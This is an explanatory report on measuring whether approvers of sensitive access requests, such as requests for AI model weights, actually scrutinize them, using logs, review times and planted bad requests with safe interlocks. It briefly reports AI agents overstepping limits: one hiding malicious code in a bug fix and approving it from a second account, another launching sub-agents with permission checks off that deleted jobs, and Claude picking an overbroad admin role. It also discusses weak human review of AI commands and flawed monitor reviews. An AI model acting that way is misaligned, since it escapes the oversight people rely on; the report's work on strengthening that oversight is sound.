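# Testing whether approvers scrutinize requests by planting deliberately bad ones

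## Approval rules for sensitive access and what they are meant to catch

Many organisations require a second person, the approver, to consent before a sensitive action takes effect. Banks use this rule for vaults and large payments, software companies for changes to important code, and AI companies for access to the files that make up their models. An automated check can act as the approver, but more often the approver is a colleague with a queue of requests and other work to do.

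An approval record shows who approved a request and when, but it is not enough to tell whether the approver read the request or would have approved anything. One way to find out is to hide a seeded request, which a careful approver should refuse, among the ordinary ones and see whether it gets approved. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners in much the same way, and researchers have tried the method on journal reviewers and hospital staff.

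### One request, from start to finish

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guards its weights because a thief could use them to run the model on outside machines, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have published enough about their approval systems for a reader to follow a request through them.

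Suppose an engineer needs to load a model's weights to find out why it produces garbled text on a new type of chip. Under the design Anthropic described in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), she would start the day without access to them, because nobody has lasting access to critical systems. Instead, staff "must ask a coworker for time-limited access with a business justification".

When she asks for access, Anthropic's 2025 rules require her to give a justification and prove who she is with a physical security key, a small device that an attacker cannot copy over the internet. At OpenAI, she would use an internal service named AccessManager. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), users search there for the resource they want, and a language model suggests a role, meaning a named bundle of permissions, that grants access to it. The suggestion should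 steer people away from generic roles that grant far more access than they need.

AccessManager then passes the request to the approvers listed in a policy for that resource. The approver presumably sees the engineer's name, the resource, the role, the reason and the duration. Neither company describes the approver's screen in these documents, and that omission matters because what the screen shows limits what the approver can notice.

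If the approver consents, the system grants access for a limited time. Anthropic wants the consent given at the time of the request, which rules out blanket permission granted in advance. Access then expires automatically at both companies, though neither says after how many hours. The log remains, and a useful entry would include the requester, the approver, the reason as typed, the exact permissions, and the times of request, decision and expiry. Few of the measurements in later sections are possible without those fields.

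Multi-party authorization is a rule that an action needs the consent of at least two people. If it needs exactly two, it is called a two-person rule. Anthropic compares its version, "two-party control", to a vault that opens only with two keys held by different people. The requester counts as one of the two, so only one other person has to approve. The quorum is the number of approvers who must consent, out of those eligible. If any one of eight colleagues can approve the engineer's request, the quorum is one out of eight; a stricter company might require two. A large pool of eligible approvers gets requests answered faster, but it also lets a requester pick the colleague least likely to ask questions.

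### What AI companies say they require

Anthropic has published the most detail. In 2023 it recommended two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. It argued that even small labs could manage this, and said it was still adopting the practice itself. In May 2025 it announced two-party authorization for weight access as one of more than 100 security controls, and the rule has stayed on its public lists since. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again said that a second employee must approve requests for weights, but it withheld some of the text on this point, citing public safety. In July 2026 it wrote on its transparency page that it protects its models with two-party controls, a check on each user's access and multifactor authentication.

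The next risk report came out in August 2026. According to a security blogger's reading of it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two-party approval was still among ten listed controls, and Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. There may be good security reasons for that, but an outsider cannot tell whether the two-party rule applies to everybody or has exceptions.

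In its 2024 post, OpenAI required multi-party approval for access to storage that holds weights and for merging code into the branch that runs its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, includes multi-party approval, multifactor authentication and detailed logging among its examples of access controls on unreleased weights. OpenAI doesn't specify in either document how many people must approve a request.

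Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is vaguer and has no explicit two-person rule. The nearest thing is a footnote, where Google writes that its Security Level 3 "may include" measures to prevent unilateral access. Google recommends that level for models that have substantially sped up AI development. For models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, it recommends a lower level, whose possible measures include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks. Google adds that its actual security may commonly exceed these baselines, so the lack of an explicit rule is weak evidence about what its engineers have to do in practice.

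For anyone who wants to test approvers, the most important detail in Anthropic's documents is that the company's 2025 security standard covers "basic" insiders but leaves "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who *can request* time-limited access to them. That includes everyone who could file the engineer's request. Anthropic kept this exclusion in February 2026, and ai.rud.is found it again in the August report.

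Anthropic does not promise that requiring a second person will stop a dishonest requester. It says the requirement is meant to protect against stolen accounts. An attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs another employee's approval, so a single compromise is less likely to expose the weights. This is a sensible aim, but it depends almost entirely on the approver's attention. If the second employee approves every request, the requirement only delays the attacker by a few minutes and adds a log entry.

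### What an approver can and cannot catch

A careful approver can find four kinds of fault in a request, provided that the right information is within reach.

| Fault | Example | What the approver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | A recruiter's account asks for model weights | The requester's job and current project |
| Excessive scope | The task concerns one model; the request covers the storage for all of them, for a month | What the role opens, and how long such a task takes |
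| Missing or false reason | The reason is "need access", or cites a task that somebody closed weeks ago | The task itself, or a moment to ask the requester |
| Purpose and action do not match | The stated purpose is to read an error log; the role allows copying weights elsewhere | The exact permissions, next to the stated purpose |

How far a miss is the approver's fault depends on the right-hand column. If a role has an opaque name, such as "research-storage-contributor-2", a conscientious approver is as likely to miss a problem as a lazy one. Scope needs particular care when software proposes the role. OpenAI acknowledged that its model could suggest the wrong role and relied on the requester, and then any approvers required by the policy, to notice. Approvers add a safeguard only if they compare the role with the task rather than assume that the software chose well.

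Approvers can't detect other faults by reading the request. The engineer may have a true reason, ask for exactly what she needs, and still intend to copy the weights once she has access. An attacker with a stolen account may study old requests and write one just like them, which an approver could discover by phoning the real employee. Approvers also can't see what happens after they grant access. AI companies have other controls for that stage, such as Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

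The approver may also be conspiring with the requester, or one attacker may hold both accounts, which makes a quorum that counts accounts weaker than one that counts people. An AI agent used two accounts this way in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave models internet access during a hacking exercise. According to ai.rud.is, the agent attacked a real open-source software project by hiding malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

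Because of these limits, a seeded request has to contain a fault that a careful person could find with the information at hand. Otherwise, a miss is evidence about the screen or the rule, not about the approver.

### The rule, the record and the check

People who ask whether an approval control "works" tend to conflate three questions: whether the rule exists, whether staff followed it, and whether the approver checked anything. They can easily mistake a yes to one for a yes to the others.

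Policies and system settings show whether the rule exists. The companies' public statements are mostly evidence of this kind. They are worth having because a company that publishes a rule can be embarrassed by breaking it, but they show only that the rule exists.

The log only partly shows whether staff followed the rule. An auditor can check each grant of access for a matching approval by someone other than the requester. Access that never produced a request is harder to check. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research sometimes makes exceptions vital. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a cut in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access needs no request, so no approver ever sees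 it. The reported cut suggests that some of these accounts remain, three years after Anthropic recommended a design without them.

Neglect can also lead to bypasses. ai.rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An approval log would not have shown the problem, and monitoring did not cover these agents. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

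The remaining question is whether the approver scrutinized the request, meaning that they examined it and would have refused a bad one. An approver can have a perfect compliance record without scrutinizing anything. Anthropic's own reports give some reason to worry about this inside AI companies. Its coding tool, Claude Code, usually shows a person any command outside a pre-approved list before running it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought the likely cause was that people stop being careful because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. In August Anthropic described a lapse in another kind of review. Automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, and human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms.

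Neither case concerns access to weights, but the cause Anthropic suspects is low prevalence, meaning that few requests are improper, and that is surely true of weight requests too. An approver could go for years without seeing a bad one. Still, requests for weights are probably much rarer than coding commands, and an approver who knows what is at stake may well take more care. Anthropic also didn't say how often its reviewers missed something, which an outsider would need to know.

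### Scoring an approver

Every request is either proper or improper, and the approver either approves or refuses it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a company that planted 20 improper requests among 400 proper ones.

| | Approver refuses | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeded (improper) request** | Catch: 13 | Miss: 7 |
| **Proper request** | False rejection: 12 | Correct approval: 388 |

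The catch rate is the share of seeded requests that approvers refuse or escalate, for instance to the security team. Here it is 13 out of 20, or 65%. The miss rate is the remaining 35%. The false rejection rate is the share of proper requests that approvers refuse, here 12 out of 400, or 3%. If an approver questions a request and then approves it, that is not a false rejection, though it takes some of two people's time.

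The catch rate means little without the false rejection rate. An approver who refuses every request without reading any has a catch rate of 100%. One who refuses half of all requests at random will catch about half of the bad ones and turn away about half of the good ones. The sign of scrutiny is the gap between the two rates, 65% against 3% in the example, because only an approver who can tell bad requests from good ones will refuse the bad ones much more often.

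In ordinary operation nobody can fill in the top row of the table. Real improper requests are rare, and the ones that got through are by definition the ones that nobody noticed. There are three ways around this:

- Records: an analyst looks in the existing log for signs of inattention, such as approvals within seconds or an approver who has never refused anything.
- Seeded requests: a tester plants improper requests in the normal workflow, with a technical block (an interlock) so that an approval opens nothing, and counts the catches.
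- Covert exercises: an authorised team, unannounced to the approvers, tries to get an improper request through the whole approval chain by any agreed means, including a persuasive phone call.

Records are the cheapest of these, since a company that logs its approvals already has them.

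## What rejection rates and review times reveal about scrutiny

The rejection rate, the share of requests that approvers refuse, is the easiest figure to take from an approval log, but it doesn't separate refusals of bad requests from refusals of good ones. People therefore judge too soon when they suspect a rubber stamp because an approver has refused nothing in three years, or relax because she refuses one request in twenty.

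### The arithmetic of refusals

The rejection rate R depends on the prevalence p (the share of requests that are improper), the catch rate c and the false rejection rate f:

R = p·c + (1 − p)·f

The first term covers improper requests that the approver catches. The second covers proper requests that she refuses, perhaps because she misread them.

Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are improper (p = 0.2%) and approvers wrongly refuse 1% of the proper ones (f = 1%). A careful approver who catches 90% of improper requests will refuse about 12 requests on average, of which 1.8 are improper and about 10 are proper. An approver who catches no improper requests will still refuse about 10. Chance can hide a gap that small, because the second approver will refuse 12 or more in roughly three out of ten batches of 1,000.

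A longer log reduces the role of chance, but the analyst still has to guess f, which is a worse problem. Suppose the log is long enough to establish that R is 1.2%, and the analyst somehow knows that p is 0.2%. If f is 1.0%, the approver catches practically every bad request. If f is 1.1%, she catches about half of them, and if f is 1.2%, about one in a hundred. Nobody knows an approver's false rejection rate that precisely, so the analyst can't tell from the log whether the approver catches nearly all bad requests or almost none.

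The rejection rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate, but calculating it requires an investigation to find what share of requests were improper. An approver can't refuse more improper requests than she refuses in total, so the catch rate c can't be higher than the rejection rate R divided by the improper share p. If an investigation after a breach found that 2% of last year's requests were improper, and the approver refused 0.5% of all requests, she caught at most a quarter of the improper ones.

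The rejection rate does not work as a target. An approver told to refuse 3% of the 1,000 requests can pick any 30. If she picks blindly, she has about a 6% chance of catching at least one of the two bad ones, and she will annoy about 30 honest colleagues by refusing their requests.

### Why Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for upcoming work. Anthropic suspects that users approve prompts without paying attention, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

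Comparing plans with commands is more informative than the 97% alone. Claude Code's users are willing to reject plans, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain why they reject so few commands. But users could review both with equal attention and still reject plans more often. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, or because reading it reminded her of something she forgot to ask for. A command to list the files in a folder gives her little to disagree with, especially if it carries out a plan she has already accepted.

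The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Perhaps the users who still see most of the prompts are the cautious ones, in which case the 97% is more worrying than it looks. Or the commands that still trigger prompts may be mostly routine. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since a better model that proposes fewer bad commands would push the rate up too.

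Some users may also have shifted their attention from approving actions in advance to watching the work as it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let more sessions run without approving each action; new users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Watching instead of approving can be sensible for code, where a user can undo many mistakes. It would be a poor way to protect model weights, because interrupting afterwards can't undo a theft.

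Anthropic's suspicion may still be right. Anthropic has better evidence for it than approval rates, from an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers planted.

Automated approvers raise the same problem. In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands in the user's place. Anthropic tested it on two separate sets of actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 0.2% of all actions went beyond what the user wanted, a classifier with those error rates would block about six actions in 1,000. If it caught none of those but blocked ordinary actions at the same rate, it would still block about four.

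In August, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and called this evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". The argument is weak because, at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block even if every action is harmless. The separate measurements are much better evidence that the classifier works.

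### A court that approved almost everything

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on US government applications to wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists, and only the government appears before it. The court is a good test case because its approval rate was close to 100% and auditors later checked some of the applications it had approved.

The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the approval rate of over 99% often cited in the press covered only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least a week earlier. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then indicates what she is inclined to do. The government can respond by adding facts, accepting narrower terms,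 asking for a hearing or dropping the application, and it usually has a good idea of the judge's answer before it files a final version.

The court had just begun to count these changes. Walton wrote that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, not counting corrections of typing errors. He admitted that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. CIO, a trade magazine, quoted the law professor Stephen Vladeck calling the data "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was objecting to. His criticism is fair, because the count treats shortening a wiretap by a month the same as removing a target because the evidence is thin.

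Since 2015 the law has required yearly figures for applications granted, modified and denied. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that involved electronic surveillance and modified eight of them. The court also received 257 proposed applications, a slightly wider group that includes physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The approval rate was therefore 100% for final applications and 61% for proposed ones, counting only those granted as proposed.

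For the second count, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also treats an application as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the court wouldn't grant it. A modification is a substantive change to the order that the government proposed, such as a shorter duration or a different description of the target. Even this count misses some scrutiny, because it doesn't include cases where the government only added facts to its application after the court raised questions.

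A log of requests for model weights can mislead in the same way. Suppose an approver messages an engineer to ask that a request for a month's access be cut to a week, and the engineer edits it. If the system keeps only the edited version, the log shows one request and one approval, with no sign that the approver asked for a change. The system can easily avoid this by keeping every version, including those that requesters withdraw.

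Those changes are decent evidence that the court read what it received, but much weaker evidence that it would have noticed a false statement. Since 2001 the FBI has tried to keep its applications accurate through the Woods Procedures, which require the case agent to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor to review the file and sign a form. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. After the auditors raised concerns, the Justice Department notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of them.

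The department judged four of the errors material, but thought that none undermined the court's finding of probable cause, the legal threshold for surveillance. Many were wrong dates or typing errors. One application described the target as returning from a country of particular concern, when the file showed him returning from another continent. Another said that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but omitted that he had done so to provoke the police. The auditors found a further 209 statements without adequate support in the file, although the FBI later located the support elsewhere. An earlier review by the same office, of the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, had found 17 significant errors or omissions, WRVO reported.

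It would be unfair to blame the judges for missing most of these errors, because they relied on the government for the facts. A judge who reads that a man flew home from one country cannot know that he flew home from another. The supervisors have less of an excuse, because they had to compare the application with the file, which is how the auditors found most of the errors. The only record the auditors found of the supervisors' reviews was a signature, so the auditors could not tell whether a supervisor had traced every statement to its source or just signed.

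The audit can't provide a catch rate for either group. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment rather than at random, and they looked only at applications that had passed review, so the count leaves out any errors that supervisors caught and corrected beforehand. The audit does show that a court can send back a quarter of its cases for changes and still approve applications that contain false statements.

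### Review time as a floor test

Timestamps are most useful for checking whether anybody could have read the material in the time the approver took. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, 1,500 words of supporting documents take six minutes to read. If the approver opened the request and approved it 40 seconds later, she didn't read it all. This check requires the time she opened the request, because the gap between submission and decision also includes time she spent on other things.

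The best evidence comes from search warrants, which police can usually get only if a judge finds probable cause. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications in Utah's electronic warrant system, which logs when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. Judges eventually approved 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. After allowing for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

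That conclusion depends on what a judge needs to read. In interviews, judges told the researchers that warrants contain repeated passages and standard language, that some are resubmissions they had already seen, and that drunk-driving cases may need less thought. De Figueiredo and colleagues adjusted for each of these and got consistent results. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that there were some inaccuracies. Electronic forms probably don't explain the speed, because a 1985 American study of 84 observed warrant proceedings found that they took a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

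An average review time can hide very fast approvals, because a few long reviews pull it up. Utah Public Radio reported on nearly 9,400 warrants from a single year. The average review took about eight minutes, but judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in less than three minutes and about 3% in less than 30 seconds. An analyst should therefore apply the floor test to each approval separately and count the failures, assuming a fast reading speed and allowing no time for boilerplate.

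Passing the test is very weak evidence of scrutiny, because an approver can leave a request open while doing something else. An approver who fails may still have had good grounds for a quick decision, if she already knew the project well or someone else had done the reading, as staff lawyers do at the surveillance court. The test also allows only for the time needed to read the request, and checking the stated reason against a project record or phoning the requester takes longer.

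Software teams also have plenty of timestamps, but these often don't measure review time. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers code changes that AI agents wrote and projects merged, or accepted into their code. Of 230 such changes in May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. Time to merge sets only an upper limit on review time, since a change that waited four hours may have been reviewed for ten seconds.

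Amplifying didn't count defects, so its figures don't show whether the fast reviews missed more. Even a count of the defects reviewers found wouldn't show this. Small changes take less time to review and contain fewer mistakes, so fast reviewers would find fewer defects even if they were just as careful. A reviewer who finds nothing may also have received good code, which is the problem of unknown prevalence again. A fair comparison needs changes of similar size whose defects are already known.

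Approvers who know they are being timed can beat the test by leaving requests open without reading them. Requesters can help by writing less, since a review of only a few seconds passes the test when the request gives a one-line reason. This is worse because it leaves even a careful approver with little to check.

### Questions, edits, opened files and clicks

A good approval system records more than decisions and times. Each of the traces below can rule something out, but people can fake all of them.

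| Trace | What it can rule out | What it cannot prove | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | A specific question rules out a blind click | That the approver weighed the answer, or that one who asks nothing is careless | Paste the same question into every request |
| Requests narrowed | That every request goes through as submitted | That the approver checked the stated reason | Requesters ask for too much so that approvers can trim it |
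| Evidence opened | If she never opened the task record, that she checked the reason against it | That she read what she opened | Open every link and close it again |
| Bulk approvals | One click on 30 unopened requests rules out separate consideration | That any of the 30 was improper | Click 30 times, quickly |
| Second approval seconds after the first | If the second approver had only just opened the request, that she read it | Carelessness, if she had opened it earlier | Wait ten minutes, then click |

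Specific questions are probably the most convincing sign of scrutiny, because an approver who hasn't read the request would find it hard to ask why a debugging task needs permission to copy files. They are also the most likely to go unrecorded, because people ask them by phone, in chat or in person, and the log then shows an approval without any questions. An organisation that wants to count questions has to make them easy to ask inside the approval system.

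Narrowing a request is stronger evidence of scrutiny when the approver cuts something that matters. Removing permission to copy weights is a decision about risk, but cutting a 30-day grant to 29 days may be a habit or a way to look busy. Both add one to a simple count of narrowed requests, so an auditor should also read a sample of the edits.

Records of supporting evidence can be gamed in a subtler way, without anyone lying. After the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that four of the 29 Woods files in its review were missing, the FBI told its field offices to account for the files behind more than 7,000 applications. The inspector general identified at least 179 more that were missing or incomplete. If an office rebuilt a file before the deadline, the Justice Department's report to the court treated it as "accounted for" and didn't mention the repair. For a weight-access log, the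 equivalent would be a project record written after the approval. The system should therefore store when each document was created as well as whether the approver opened it.

An infamous example of bulk approval involves the warrant for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, Kentucky, where police killed her during a raid in 2020. According to press reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge who reviewed it signed five such warrants within twelve minutes, an average of less than two and a half minutes each. If the five shared most of their text, the judge may have needed less time for the later ones, so the clustering alone doesn't prove neglect. But it gives an investigator reason to read those five warrants first. A "don't ask again" button is a more extreme form of bulk approval, because it covers requests that nobody has written yet.

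Rapid second approvals matter only where a request needs two or more approvers, which Anthropic's two-party rule doesn't require. The second approver may see her colleague's approval and assume somebody has checked the request. A ten-second gap between the approvals is suspicious but inconclusive, since both people may have received the request an hour earlier and read it separately. The times at which they opened it usually show whether they did. The system can also hide the first decision until the second approver has made hers, so that she isn't tempted to copy it.

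For all of these signs of scrutiny, keeping secret which approvals will be checked more closely helps more than choosing the threshold well. The Justice Department's lawyers used to tell the FBI in advance which applications they would check for accuracy, and FBI policy recommended that supervisors go through the file again before the check. Even so, 34 accuracy reviews by Justice Department and FBI lawyers found about 390 problems. The department has since told the court that its lawyers no longer plan to give advance notice.

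## How to build and deliver a deliberately bad request safely

A tester who plants a request knows whether it is improper, unlike an analyst who has only a log. But she is putting bad requests into a system that guards real weights, and a badly built test can produce a meaningless score or, much worse, give someone access to those weights.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has one of the best-documented working models. It has mixed mock cases in with its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a quality division, separate from the analysts, invents the cases and submits them through the police property room. Analysts examine evidence rather than approve requests, but many of the practical problems are the same.

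### Choosing the failure and writing the defect

The tester first chooses a failure that would matter and that approvers are supposed to stop. An approver can find four kinds of fault, and the one the tester plants determines which habit the request tests. A request from a recruiter's account tests whether approvers look at who is asking, and one that cites a closed task tests whether they look up the task. Excessive scope, or permissions that don't fit the purpose, test whether they compare the role with the work. Twenty tests of excessive scope therefore don't show whether approvers would notice that a request came from a recruiter.

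Excessive scope is a good place to start because it happens without malice. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only billing access and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check flagged the mismatch.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example wants to find out why Model A produces garbled text on a new chip. A proper request would be for two days of read access to the model's weights. The tester then changes one thing in that request. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, prescribes the same order: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified reference, and introduce one known change. If the tester changes two things, she can't tell which one the approver noticed.

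| Version | What the engineer asks for | Where the defect shows | What the approver has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | To read Model A's weights for two days | Nowhere: the project record explains that the fault appears only on Model A | Approve |
| Easy | To read the weights of every model for two days | In the request itself | Read the request |
| Medium | A role for two days, "for work on Model A" | In the role's description on the screen, which lists Models A and B | Compare the role with the project |
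| Hard | To read Model A's weights for two days | In the linked project record, which explains that the fault also appears on a small public model and that the team will use that one | Open the record and read it |

These grades measure how many steps the approver must take to find the defect, not how much harm an approval would do, which the tester should record separately. In this set, the easy version would also expose the most. An approver who catches it but misses the hard one may only skim requests, or may sensibly save her effort for those with the highest stakes. A second easy version with low stakes, such as a plainly visible request for ten days instead of two, would help the tester tell which.

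Next, the tester has to confirm that an attentive approver could find each defect. She can give all the requests, including the proper ones, to a few people who do the same job but won't be tested. They should see exactly what an approver sees, have plenty of time, and write down which requests they would refuse and why. If most of them miss the hard defect, she needs to make it easier to find. If they refuse a proper request, it has a fault the tester overlooked. Because these people know they are looking for faults, their success shows only that the defects can be found, and a busy approver will probably catch fewer.

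The answer key can also be wrong. Houston's quality staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine while preparing it. They expected only cocaine, but the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In an access system, somebody might narrow a role the week before the test so that it no longer covers Model B. An approver who reads the description carefully would then be right to approve the request. The tester should recheck every request on the day she submits it.

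### The matched control

The proper version in the table is the matched control, a good request that resembles the bad one in everything except the defect. It shows whether approvers refuse the bad request because of the defect or because of something else, such as an unfamiliar requester or general caution after a security briefing.

Ordinary requests are a weaker comparison than matched controls because they may come from people the approver knows, for projects she has heard of, and she may approve them for those reasons. If she refuses 60% of the seeded requests and 3% of ordinary ones, she looks very discerning. But if she also refuses 50% of the matched controls, most of that difference comes from her suspicion of strangers.

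Research on AI advice has run into the same problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI help. Researchers tried three ways to make them less trusting, including a standing disclaimer and highlights on uncertain words. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. A test that counted only rejected bad advice would have rated some of those interventions as successes.

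The hard version needs a control with an equally long project record, or approvers might learn to associate long records with bad requests. The tester should send controls and seeded requests in random order and well apart in time, since an approver who saw two near-identical requests in one afternoon would realize both were part of a test.

### Putting both requests through the ordinary workflow

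Seeded requests and controls should arrive the way real requests do, with the same form and notifications and a plausible requester. People who handle the same material every day are very good at spotting tells, which are accidental features that reveal a test. Houston's analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and that several kits had consecutive case numbers. One firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. By the end of 2018, analysts had identified 51 (about 6%) of the 861 completed tests that nobody had told them to expect. They may have suspected others without reporting them.

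Small details can reveal that an access request is planted, such as a project record created that morning or unusually good punctuation in the stated reason. Airport X-ray tests have a similar problem with planted images.

The requester's name is harder to fake, because a good approver may phone her. Several Houston police officers allowed the quality division to submit requests in their names, and the division told them after each submission so that a follow-up question wouldn't catch them out. For weight requests it is safer to brief the engineer beforehand, since the call may come within a minute. (Invented employees belong to covert exercises, which test more than the approver's reading.)

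The engineer also needs to know what to say if the approver asks why she needs Model B. She should reply that the project doesn't involve Model B and that she took the role the software suggested. She shouldn't argue for the access. If she invents a clever reason, the test measures whether the approver can resist persuasion, and an approval no longer shows that the approver failed to read the request.

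### What counts as a catch

The tester has to fix the scoring rules before she sees any answers, or she will be tempted to give popular colleagues the benefit of the doubt. Besides a refusal or an escalation, a question that exposes the defect counts as a catch. For the medium version, the rules might look like this:

| What the approver does | Score |
|---|---|
| Refuses, or sends the request to the security team | Catch |
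| Holds the request and asks why the project needs Model B | Catch |
| Cuts the role to Model A and approves that | Catch |
| Asks about Model B, hears that the project doesn't need it, and approves the role anyway | Miss |
| Asks whether it is urgent, then approves | Miss |
| Approves, then reports a doubt ten minutes later | Miss, with the report noted |
| Refuses because a cost code is missing | Catch, but for an unrelated reason: report separately |
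| Doesn't answer before the test ends | No score: report separately |

Counting the late doubt as a miss is harsh, because she was right to report it and the organisation should thank her. But a real intruder might have copied the weights in those ten minutes. The cost-code refusal counts as a catch, but it doesn't show that the approver spotted the planted flaw. The matched control should also lack the code, so that an approver who refuses for that reason refuses both requests and gets no credit for telling them apart.

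The tester needs the approver's reason for her decision, as well as the records that a good approval system already keeps. If the approver phones with a question, the engineer has to write it down.

### Making sure that an approval opens nothing

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in an unwitting passenger's luggage to test the sniffer dogs at Poprad-Tatry airport. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog detected them, but its handler removed one batch, left for another job and forgot the second batch. The passenger flew to Dublin with explosives in his bag. Three days later, Irish police raided his flat and arrested him. HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* reports that a bag of explosives was lost in much the same way during a French exercise six years earlier. The Slovak Spectator (2010) reported that Slovakia kept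 training its dogs but banned real explosive samples in travellers' luggage.

The dog had done its job, but the accident happened because the test used live material and relied on one man to remember the clean-up. A weight-access test has the same flaw if it grants real access and relies on a tester to revoke it. The interlock has to work even if nobody remembers to act. It also has to cover the matched controls, because their requesters don't need access either.

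One kind of interlock changes only the text that the approver sees. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, and nothing dangerous could run whatever the participant clicked. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. This works well in an environment built for a study, as Anthropic's was, but it is probably the worst choice in a live approval system. A notification email might show the original, harmless text, so an attentive approver could approve the request for good reason and be wrongly recorded as missing a bad one. More seriously, the company would have a tool that shows approvers one request while the system carries out another, and a thief could use it.

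Another option is to point the request at a dummy resource, such as a believably named storage folder full of random numbers. The whole chain then runs as usual, including the final grant, so the tester also learns whether the later steps work. However, approvers who know the company's models may recognise the fake. The dummy may also be less isolated than it looks, because the role may bring other permissions with it or an administrator may later reuse the folder's name for real files. The dummy should sit in a separate account that shares no permissions with the real storage, and the tester should try to reach real weights from it before anyone else gets access.

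In the third design, the request names the real resource and looks ordinary to the approver, but the component that issues access after approval refuses any request on a list of tests. This design gives the approver the fewest clues that the request is a test, but its failures are the most dangerous, because only the block keeps an approval from granting access to the weights. If the component can't reach the list and grants access by default, the test gives out real access. If the approver narrows the request and the system gives the edited version a new number, that version may not be on the list. An administrator may also see an approved request that seems stuck and grant it by hand.

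For a live system that controls access to model weights, blocking execution is still probably the best choice if there is a separate barrier behind it. The tester can pick a requester who has no current need for weights and have the storage system refuse her account during the test. She could then get real access only if both barriers failed. The component that blocks execution should also refuse every request when it can't read the list of test requests, and every edited version of a test request should keep the original's test status. A rehearsal on something harmless, including an edited request and a manual grant, would find most mistakes without putting the weights at risk.

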